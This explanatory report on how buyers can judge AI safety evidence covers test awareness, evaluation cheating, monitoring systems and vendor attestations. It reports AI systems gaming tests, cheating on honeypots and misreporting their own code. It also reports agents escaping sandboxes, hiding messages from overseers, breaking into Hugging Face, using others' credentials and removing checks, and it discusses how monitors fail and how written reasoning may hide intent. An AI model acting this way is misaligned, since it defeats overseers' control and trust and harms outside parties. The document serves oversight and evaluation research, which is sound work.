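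### Whether awareness changes behaviour, and by how much

Recognising a test is a problem only if it changes how the model behaves. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) note in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that recognition has already affected the results of some alignment tests. The usual worry is that it makes models look better than they are. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien suggests that a model might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities, or present itself as safer and more cooperative than it is.

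Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite when they tested whether agents respect warnings they come across during a task. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. A buyer who read only the test scores would have overestimated how often the models ignore warnings in real use.

The model's success depended on what it thought was being tested. Infobae reports that 46.1% of attempts succeeded overall. The rate was 61.3% when the model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when it thought the test was about resisting prompt injection, which means ignoring malicious instructions planted in the material it reads. In the second case, the model presumably mistook the genuine warning for a planted one and ignored it, as it thought it should.

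These figures alone do not prove cause and effect, because the tasks that misled a model may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen therefore ran an experiment in which telling the agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or an incorrect objective changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The comparison with real use is weaker evidence than this experiment, because the researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models, all from one company.

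A small experiment on Anthropic's models found the more familiar pattern, in which a model cheats less when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, and added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covers one deliberately chosen environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. It doesn't necessarily conflict with the OpenAI result, because the added line told the model what the test measured as well as that it was a test, and Hsu and Arnesen found that information about the objective is what changes behaviour.

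peralice had first noticed that Fable 5.2 hardly ever seemed to cheat on a set of honeypots. On closer inspection, some of its apparently honest answers misdescribed the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary programming task that had exploitable flaws but was not built as a honeypot. Fable 5.2 may thus have become better at avoiding recognisable traps without becoming equally honest elsewhere.

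Training can also teach a model to behave badly when it is being graded. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. The model did no worse than the normal one on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading. But when a prompt announced that the work would be graded and the grader was clearly visible, it would do things it otherwise refused to do, such as help with a terrorist plot. Tests disguised as ordinary conversation would miss this danger entirely, while obvious tests would exaggerate how dangerous the model is in ordinary conversation.

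Buyers therefore have no standard correction to apply to a test score. Recognising a test can raise or lower a model's score, and the effect varies between models in the same family and depends on what the model infers the tester wants. In some cases nobody knows how large the effect is. In 2025 OpenAI trained o3 to avoid covert actions (rule-breaking that a model hides), and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company warned that part of the improvement might come from the model recognising the tests more often.

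### GPT-5.6 Sol and the three time horizons

A model can also spoil a measurement by exploiting faults in the test, whether or not it behaves differently outside the test. This happened in June 2026, when METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave the model more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, and recorded how consistently it finished each one. The time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

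METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored those attempts.

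| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Each way of scoring the cheating attempts has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with solving a problem it bypassed. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and adds that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model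 cheats.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. When the outside test failed, the evaluator relied partly on the vendor's statements. The conclusion may well be correct, but it is less independent than a reader would expect from an external evaluation.

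METR also drew some reassurance from the misconduct. Because OpenAI had detected and disclosed cheating and concealment, METR reasoned that the company would probably notice more serious problems too. METR also said that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. The second point is stronger than the first, because catching a model that misbehaves openly is only weak evidence of being able to catch one that hides its misbehaviour well. METR comes close to conceding this when it says that ruling out evasion requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which the usual pre-release tests do not provide.

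### More realistic and better-designed tests

Developers can respond to evaluation awareness by making tests harder to recognise. Kumari reports that Anthropic now builds scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI also wants its tests to become more realistic as its models improve. Even a perfect imitation of real work would arouse some suspicion, because the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study suspected a test in up to 23.5% of real cases. Developers should therefore compare the rate of suspicion in tests with the rate in real use instead of aiming for zero. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly, which is promising because it would show whether more realistic tests predict behaviour better. Only someone with access to logs of real use can do this.

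According to Business Standard, Anthropic's November 2026 paper recommends that testers start with a clearly defined question about the behaviour they are examining, and that they distinguish tests that observe how a model behaves from tests of whether a particular change caused the behaviour. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment is good evidence for this advice, since their simple comparison of tests with real use could not have shown that the model's guess about the objective was what mattered. However, telling every model the objective would not solve the problem, because users don't say which of a model's good qualities they are relying on.

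The paper also recommends judging whole conversations. A second model plays the user and reacts to each answer, and the tested model fails if any of its answers is inappropriate. One of Anthropic's examples is a user who gradually presents a romance scam as help for a widowed relative, through questions that each look harmless. This test covers the long exchanges at which GPT-Red is weak. It also produces higher failure rates. If a model gives a bad answer 2% of the time and each answer is independent, it will fail about 18% of ten-answer conversations. A buyer comparing two suppliers therefore needs to know whether each counted failed answers or failed conversations.

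Anthropic also advises testers to use questions that a model cannot have seen in training, and to count unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on a test that only rewards refusals, but it would not help a person in crisis.

OpenAI has evidence that a more open-ended search finds failures that fixed tests can miss. It gives auditing agents a large amount of computing power to search adversarially for failures. Infobae reports that these audits caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task, removing validation checks that blocked them, and fabricating records without telling the user. Kumari writes that, alongside realistic tests, Anthropic plans to keep separate lines of evidence that do not require fooling the model, such as monitoring it once it is in use.

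## What records from deployed systems show about output monitoring

A monitor examines what the model does in real use, so it does not have to imitate that use. How much it can detect depends first on which records it receives.

### What a monitor can read

A monitor that reads the final text, which is the answer the user sees, can catch an insult or an invented refund policy, but the text may not match what the assistant did. Suppose an employee asks the firm's assistant to change a customer's address, and the assistant replies that the address is now up to date. If it changed the wrong customer's address, only the tool call, which records the command sent to the customer database, shows the mistake.

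Some misbehaviour is hard to see in any single tool call. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. While solving a problem, the model noticed that other systems had submitted private solutions and tried to get them. A scanner blocked its first attempt, but the model got around it in steps that could each look acceptable. In response, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory (the sequence of actions in a job).

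Judging actions one at a time can also produce many false alarms. If a monitor flags 1% of sound actions, and its errors are independent, a job of 100 sound actions has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Trajectory monitors also have to limit interruptions. OpenAI made the first version of its trajectory monitor deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt users less.

A monitor may also receive the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. In the scanner case, the model wrote in its reasoning, and even in its comments to the user, that it was trying to get around the scanner. Anyone who read either would have known this without inferring it from the model's actions.

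| Record | What it can add | Who usually sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Final text | Wrong or harmful answers | The user and the buyer, and the developer if the contract allows it |
| Tool calls | What the assistant did, as opposed to what it reported | Whoever runs the tools, often the buyer |
| Action sequence | Steps that do harm only in combination | Anyone who keeps complete logs of a job |
| Chain of thought | Reasons for an action, and plans not yet carried out | Mainly the developer |
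| Network and server logs | Effects on other computers | Whoever runs those computers |

A buyer often sees less than the developer. METR could read GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, but ordinary customers usually get a summary at most. The firm can therefore check what its assistant did to the customer database but may have no record of why it did so. The developer, however, does not know which address was correct.

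Buyers can still use some monitors that the developer supplies. OpenAI offers an "auto-review" mode in its Codex programming tool. In this mode, a second model reads any tool call that needs special permission and, before the call runs, either blocks it or asks the user to confirm.

### How many alarms are real

Suppose the firm's monitor flags 90% of faulty answers and 1% of sound ones (both numbers are invented). At a fault rate of 1 in 100, a month's million requests produce 10,000 faulty answers and 990,000 sound ones. The monitor flags 9,000 of the faulty answers and 9,900 of the sound ones, so slightly less than half of the answers it flags are faulty.

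Now suppose the supplier repairs most of the fault, so it appears in only 1 in 100,000 requests. The monitor catches 9 of the 10 faulty answers but still flags about 10,000 sound ones.

| Share of requests with the fault | Faulty answers a month | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 9,900 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
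| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 9 | About 10,000 | 0.09% |

The monitor's accuracy is the same in every row, but the fault becomes rarer. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewing the alarms in the last row takes about 830 hours a month, or more than 90 hours for each real fault. A reviewer who has just dismissed a thousand false alarms may also dismiss the real one. For half of the alarms to be real at this rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0009%. A supplier that quotes only a detection rate has omitted the false-alarm rate, which matters more here.

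Most monitors score each item and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases missed faults. The scores help find faults only if faulty items tend to score higher than sound ones. A monitor that checks the purchasing assistant's recommendations one at a time gives biased and unbiased ones similar scores. A threshold that flags 1% of the unbiased recommendations therefore flags about 1% of the biased ones. At any threshold, reading the flagged recommendations is no better than reading a random sample.

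For faults that do look different, a second check on the flagged items can save a lot of work. If the second check also has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the alarms in the last row of the table fall to about 8 true and 100 false. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second model given the same text as the first may well misjudge the same answers, so it is better to give the second check additional material.

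### How OpenAI monitors its own models

OpenAI uses a series of checks of this kind on its internal work. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes four automated layers, followed by a human response. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions* explains the first three. First, probes screen the model's activations, with settings that accept some false alarms so that they miss less. A model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If that model flags something, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened from the available transcripts and can run code to check the evidence.

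OpenAI uses two kinds of investigating agent. One looks for emergencies, such as an agent that has escaped from its sandbox (the isolated computer it is supposed to work on), and the other looks for behaviour worth studying. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article on the same post, when the work is sensitive the system also compares the transcript with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. With this check, the monitor no longer depends only on what the model wrote.

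OpenAI is still assessing whether the first layer detects unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic that the first does not flag. Such a sample gives an estimate of what the first layer misses. If the first layer of the firm's monitor missed 1,000 faulty answers a month, the sample would include about 50 of them, which is enough for an estimate. If it missed one a month, the sample would include a missed fault only about once in 20 months. The method also works only if the next layer detects the faults in the sample.

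A monitor's detection rate applies only to the traffic it reads. One that detects 90% of faults but reads only half of the traffic will detect 45% of all faults. Diario TI reports that, for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI monitors every evaluation, every setting in which the model can use tools, and every run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). It also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most work by models that it ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI monitors only part of its customers' use in this way, and with adjustments, so a buyer cannot assume that the same system monitors its own assistant.

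The checks are also delayed. NDTV Profit reports that internal Codex traffic and the training of frontier models skip the first layer and go straight to the reviewing model. That model checks them at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving towards a maximum interval of 30 minutes. Until then, an agent that works for several hours within one turn could do a lot before the reviewing model checks any of it.

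### When people noticed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for solutions to the test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off its usual product safeguards to measure what the models could do, and that the agents responsible for most of the intrusion ran on a research model never intended for release. Agents that were supposed to work separately had also set up a message board on an internal server.

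OpenAI published a detailed chronology in a technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour separately. The table combines OpenAI's chronology with two other cases at the company.

| What happened | When it happened | When somebody noticed | Who noticed, and from what record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents began leaving messages for one another | From 12 May | Late May | An internal OpenAI team that observed an agent doing it |
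| Agents took control of an internal server | From 26 June | 27 June, and again on 5 July | OpenAI's security responders, from an alert about network activity and a later one after the server failed |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face, during its own security response |
| Agents attacked OpenAI's research systems | 9 to 19 July | 19 July | OpenAI, from an alert about unusual account activity |
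| A long-running model published its work against instructions | Before 20 July (exact date not public) | Soon afterwards | OpenAI, during monitored internal use |
| A model in training reached the internet from an isolated environment | September | Within 15 minutes | OpenAI's misalignment monitors |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and found that agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call staff said there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Stopping that run might not have prevented the July intrusion, which happened in later runs after OpenAI had repaired the server, but it would have given the company a reason to look at the message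 board before resuming tests.

Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. One team had seen the messages in late May, and the responders had seen them on 27 June. Yet OpenAI reports that on 5 and 6 July the leaders in charge of the response were unaware of the board's existence or significance. They treated the damaged server as a security problem, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Agents had a new message board by 8 July. A better monitor would not have fixed this, because people at the company had already seen the messages.

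Nobody at OpenAI noticed the break-in at Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in. OpenAI linked the agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed it, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. If the agents had not also acted on OpenAI's systems, the company might have taken much longer to learn that they were responsible.

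The three alerts from June and July came from security tools that watch networks, servers and accounts, not from monitors that read what a model writes. Before the incident, OpenAI's monitors that read the chain of thought covered many of its frontier training runs and a large majority of its internal coding work. They did not run on these cybersecurity tests, so they could not detect anything there. The gap mattered more because OpenAI had deliberately removed other safeguards from the same tests.

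OpenAI later searched millions of training and testing records for similar behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the research model, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, while the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A reviewer who only counted flags would have missed that rise. OpenAI's later *How we measure alignment* describes tracking misalignment flags step by step during training, which could reveal such a change early if the flags are graded by severity.

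The incident is weak evidence of how often a product that OpenAI sells would do the same. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the model ran with the instructions and software of the commercial Codex product. OpenAI produced this figure itself, after it knew which behaviour to look for.

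### What faster monitoring can and cannot prevent

To test its new system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the current monitors running. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

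The result is plausible, because many of the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. One described its attack as "potentially outside intended scope" and carried on. But the replay tests the system on a case that OpenAI had already studied in detail and used to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. Diario TI notes that there is no published independent validation. A replay of one bad episode also cannot show how many false alarms the same settings would raise on ordinary work.

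Some agents refused to take part, and their reasoning shows how such false alarms could arise. One wrote that the activity was "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." A monitor that reacts to any discussion of hacking would flag this agent along with the attackers. That alarm would have been useful in July because the agent was describing a real attack, but the same rule would flag much harmless reasoning at a company whose agents routinely do legitimate security work.

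OpenAI ran a similar replay for its long-running model, on a small set of jobs in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company rated every action they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model was allowed to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran and did no damage. The command would probably have received a higher severity rating if it had been judged by what it could have done, so a buyer who reads that a monitor missed only minor cases should ask how the supplier rates severity.

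The September case is better evidence than the replays because the monitors were working on a new event. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still under way. In July, agents had internet access for 11 days before the alert that led OpenAI to them. The September response was a large improvement, but it is a single success. Nobody can calculate a detection rate without also knowing how many cases the monitors missed. OpenAI also tests its monitors with simulated attacks and audits current internal traffic, and the audits could find some of those missed cases.

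A fast alarm helps only if somebody stops the activity. Under a rule OpenAI introduced after July, responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, the default had been to let the run continue. The new rule is practical only if severe alerts are rare or easy to dismiss. A system that produced a thousand false alarms for every real one, as in the last row of the earlier table, would keep interrupting the company's research and give staff a strong incentive to raise the threshold.

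Even a quick response can come too late. OpenAI had told its long-running model to post the results of a public programming contest only on Slack, but after about an hour the model got out of its sandbox and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's model Opus 4.7. The leak was a better way to train a small model. If it had been a customer's medical file, closing the post would not have undone the harm. For irreversible actions, a check beforehand is worth more than a faster alarm afterwards, even though it slows the agent down.

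### How far a monitor can rely on written reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitorability is how well someone reading a model's written reasoning can detect what the model is doing or planning. It was high for the agents in July, but it is not guaranteed, because a model may do some of its reasoning without writing it down, or write reasons that had little to do with what it did. Gizmodo quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra showed substantially lower monitorability than earlier models.

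Training can also damage this record by accident. If developers penalise a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to leave out the suspicious part while behaving as before. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) mention at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' reasoning in this way, affecting Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic was uncertain how much the incident affecting Mythos Preview had changed the final model's reasoning. A monitor's past performance on one model is therefore weak evidence of its performance on the next, and a developer would need to measure it again after each round of training.

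Tool calls and network logs are less exposed to this problem, because a model that leaves a plan out of its reasoning still has to send commands to carry it out. But these records show the plan only once it is under way, and a reviewer may have to read many of them to work out what the plan was.

Outsiders learn about this mostly from the developers. According to Delaney and colleagues, frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any release, and the public knows very little about that use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover the most capable models, require developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. Both laws let the companies decide most of what those explanations contain. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers describe their monitoring systems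 and report misbehaviour seen in internal use, with a deliberately low threshold for what to report.

That would be useful, provided the reports also include how much traffic the monitors check and how often they raise false alarms. Without the first figure, a regulator who sees few incidents cannot tell whether the company's models behave well or its monitors check very little.

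## What documents and surveys show about vendor attestations

A supplier can tell buyers how much traffic it monitors and what incidents that monitoring has found, which buyers can seldom learn any other way. How much buyers should trust these claims depends on who checked them and what the checkers examined.

### Who signs and what they examined

The file that came with the firm's assistant could contain any of five kinds of attestation.

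| Document | Who signs it | What the signatory examined | What a buyer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own statement | The supplier | Whatever it chose to examine | The supplier is willing to make the claim in writing |
| System card | The supplier, sometimes citing outside testers | Its own tests of a named model | The supplier reports having run these tests, with these results |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm that the supplier hired | Controls around a service, above all its security | The controls were well designed and, in a Type 2 report, worked over a stated period |
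| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | A certification body that the supplier hired | The organisation's procedures for managing AI | The organisation has such procedures and follows them |
| Independent compliance audit | An outside auditor, usually hired by the developer | Whether the developer kept to a law or to its own published rules | The developer complied, apart from any lapses the auditor lists |

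SOC 2 is a reporting scheme run by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes its service and the controls around it, and an accounting firm gives an opinion on both. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is required. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountants also test whether the controls worked over several months. They might pick 25 software changes and check that someone approved each one.

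Processing integrity comes closest to covering whether an AI system works properly. It means that processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised, as judged against the supplier's own objectives for the service. If the supplier's objective is to deliver every answer to the right customer, a purchasing assistant that secretly favours one seller can still fully meet it.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning an organisation's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI. The organisation must assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard does not set a maximum failure rate for models or prescribe a test for hidden objectives.

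An employee would find it harder to plant a backdoor if the supplier restricts who can change the model's weights, and these documents can still show that an auditor has confirmed such restrictions. The restrictions do little about faults that training produces by accident.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, note that OpenAI and Anthropic publish security certifications of this kind. They see little evidence that outside assurance extends to how AI companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks. In their judgement, audit findings about a model go out of date fastest and those about company governance last longest. Buyers therefore learn the least about the model from the findings that last longest. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so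 a year-old certificate may predate three major releases.

### How much companies disclose

A system card describes a particular model, but the company largely decides what goes into it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much companies disclose, using 100 indicators: 34 on the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model and its tests, and 36 on its distribution and use. The team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted reports about themselves. The team collected the information on the other six itself, partly with AI agents whose findings people then reviewed.

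The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models.

Part of the fall since 2024 may come from changes to the survey itself. The 2025 edition used new indicators and a different set of companies, and it set stricter criteria for several indicators, according to the project's own page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). But some companies also disclosed less, which a change in scoring cannot explain. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

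Companies publish many test results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so a buyer can't tell whether a model's score reflects its ability or test answers in its training data.

A high score on the index is not evidence that a model is safe. Most indicators measure whether a company disclosed something, so a company can get the same point for disclosing alarming test results as for good ones.

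### Claims that somebody checked

Epic, a large American supplier of medical-records software, sells a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, covering about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured how often it gives a patient who develops sepsis a higher score than one who does not. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. This doesn't mean Epic was dishonest, because a model can do well on the patients its maker tested and worse on those at another hospital.

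In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the supplier Workado of falsely advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, when independent tests on general text had found it 53% accurate. Workado had also claimed to have developed the detector on a wide range of material, but the FTC alleged that the underlying model was suited only to academic text. Workado settled, and the order forbids it to make such claims without evidence.

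These two cases do not show how often suppliers' claims are wrong, because people tend to investigate claims they already doubt. Anyone with suitable examples could also easily check both accuracy figures by comparing the system's outputs with the right answers, but a buyer cannot test a supplier's account of its training data this way.

### Whether the attested model is the one in use

Even an accurate system card is of little use to the firm if its requests go to a different model. A supplier may update the model, quantize it (store its weights with fewer digits to save memory and computing power), or send easy requests to a smaller one. A reseller may do the same without the developer's knowledge. Wan and colleagues include indicators for whether a company discloses the quantization of the models it serves and keeps a public log of changes.

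One check is to send the same prompts many times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers statistically. In 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin did this for 31 commercial services that offered versions of Llama, Meta's openly released model. The answers from 11 of them differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Quantization or a software error could also cause a difference, so this does not prove fraud. The method is harder to use on a closed model, because the buyer has no trusted copy and can only compare new answers with old ones.

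Partial substitution is especially hard to detect. In an invented example, the attested model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and a cheaper model does so 60% of the time. If the supplier has replaced the model completely, the firm needs to ask the question about 190 times for a 90% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the supplier sends only one request in ten to the cheaper model, the "yes" rate falls to 69%, and the firm needs to ask about 18,000 times, roughly a hundred times as many, because the difference is a tenth the size. A dishonest supplier could also recognise the repeated question and always send it to the attested model.

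Hardware attestation avoids this guesswork. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and compute a hash of what they loaded. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software or data changes. The processor signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. If the hash covers the model's weights, the firm can compare it with the one in the supplier's documents. The firm must still trust the manufacturer and the chip, and researchers have broken such protections, sometimes with physical access to the machine.

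Cryptographic proofs can remove the need to trust the chip. The supplier publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running those weights on the firm's request produced that answer. The firm can check the proof without seeing the weights. But for large models, producing a proof takes far more computation than producing the answer, so this is not yet practical for checking a million requests a month.

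Both methods establish which computation ran, but not whether it was safe. If the firm's assistant mishandles a long e-mail thread, the supplier could still provide a valid proof that the attested model produced the answer. The methods are useful because they connect other evidence to the product. If a red team's report includes the hash of the weights it tested, the firm can confirm that its assistant uses the same weights. The firm would also need to check the instructions and filters around the model, which can change its behaviour without changing the weights.

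### Facts that only the supplier has

Despite these weaknesses, attestations can contain facts that outside testing would not uncover. Delaney and colleagues, citing Anthropic's system card, report that Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. A tester with access only to the public product could not have worked out this date from the model's answers.

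The same is true of training mistakes, such as Anthropic's accidental training on its models' written reasoning, and of incidents inside a company. Some of these disclosures, such as OpenAI's admission that GPT-6.2 was less resistant to jailbreaks, are also more credible than favourable test results, because a supplier has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it. But they can't show that the supplier has disclosed everything.

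Asking companies for information can also lead them to publish it. When companies first had to submit reports for the transparency index in 2024, they published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The decline in 2025 suggests that voluntary disclosure is easy to reverse.

An attestation also gives the firm something to enforce. The firm could write a maximum rate of confidential-data leaks into the contract and claim compensation if the assistant exceeds it. This liability gives the supplier a reason to test before signing, but it works less well against hidden faults if the law excuses honest mistakes. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids developers of the most powerful models to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable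 in the circumstances. A supplier that tested carefully and missed a rare trigger would probably be exempt.

### The audit duty in Illinois

The same Act makes Illinois the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The governor signed it in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later. There are no audits to judge yet, so only the text of the law can be assessed.

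The duty applies to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each year, an outside auditor must check whether the company published a safety framework, followed it, reported on its new models and avoided false statements. A system card can serve as the report on a new model if it contains the required information. The framework must describe how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, but the company chooses its own thresholds, so an auditor could find full compliance with a weak framework. The company also decides when it has changed a model enough to require a new report.

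The auditor's independence has similar limits because the developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The Act does not mention access to weights or activations, so an auditor may struggle to insist on inspecting the model itself. The developer may also require the auditor to read sensitive material on site and without taking notes.

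The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must explain the auditor's methods and the kind of information reviewed. Buyers should probably read that part first, since it shows whether the auditor did more than read the company's documents.

CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that before the bill passed, TechNet, a technology-industry group, objected that the audit requirement would make private auditors reach highly subjective judgements without established national standards. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, replied that specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. But without a common standard, two capable firms could still reach different verdicts on the same company.

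The Act's definition of catastrophic risk also leaves out most of what an ordinary buyer worries about. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as a model assisting with weapons or evading control. An assistant that gives 10,000 bad answers a month would normally fall outside the definition.

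Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred. It is unclear whether the July break-in at Hugging Face would have counted. An incident that doesn't cause deaths, injuries or damage on a catastrophic scale qualifies only if a model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. Incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law. The public will get only anonymised, combined information, in yearly reports due from January 2029.

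Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $3 million maximum is only 0.6% of the revenue at which the audit duty begins.

Congress could still change the duty before it begins. The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, originally would have stopped states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in areas including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors outlined a rewrite on 19 November that would keep more protective state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

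### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

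The accord's audit is more ambitious than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work, while the Illinois auditor mainly assesses whether the company followed its rules. But Business Standard points out that the accord does not set up a common auditor or specify a testing method. The six companies could therefore hire six auditors who use different tests, and a buyer could not compare the results.

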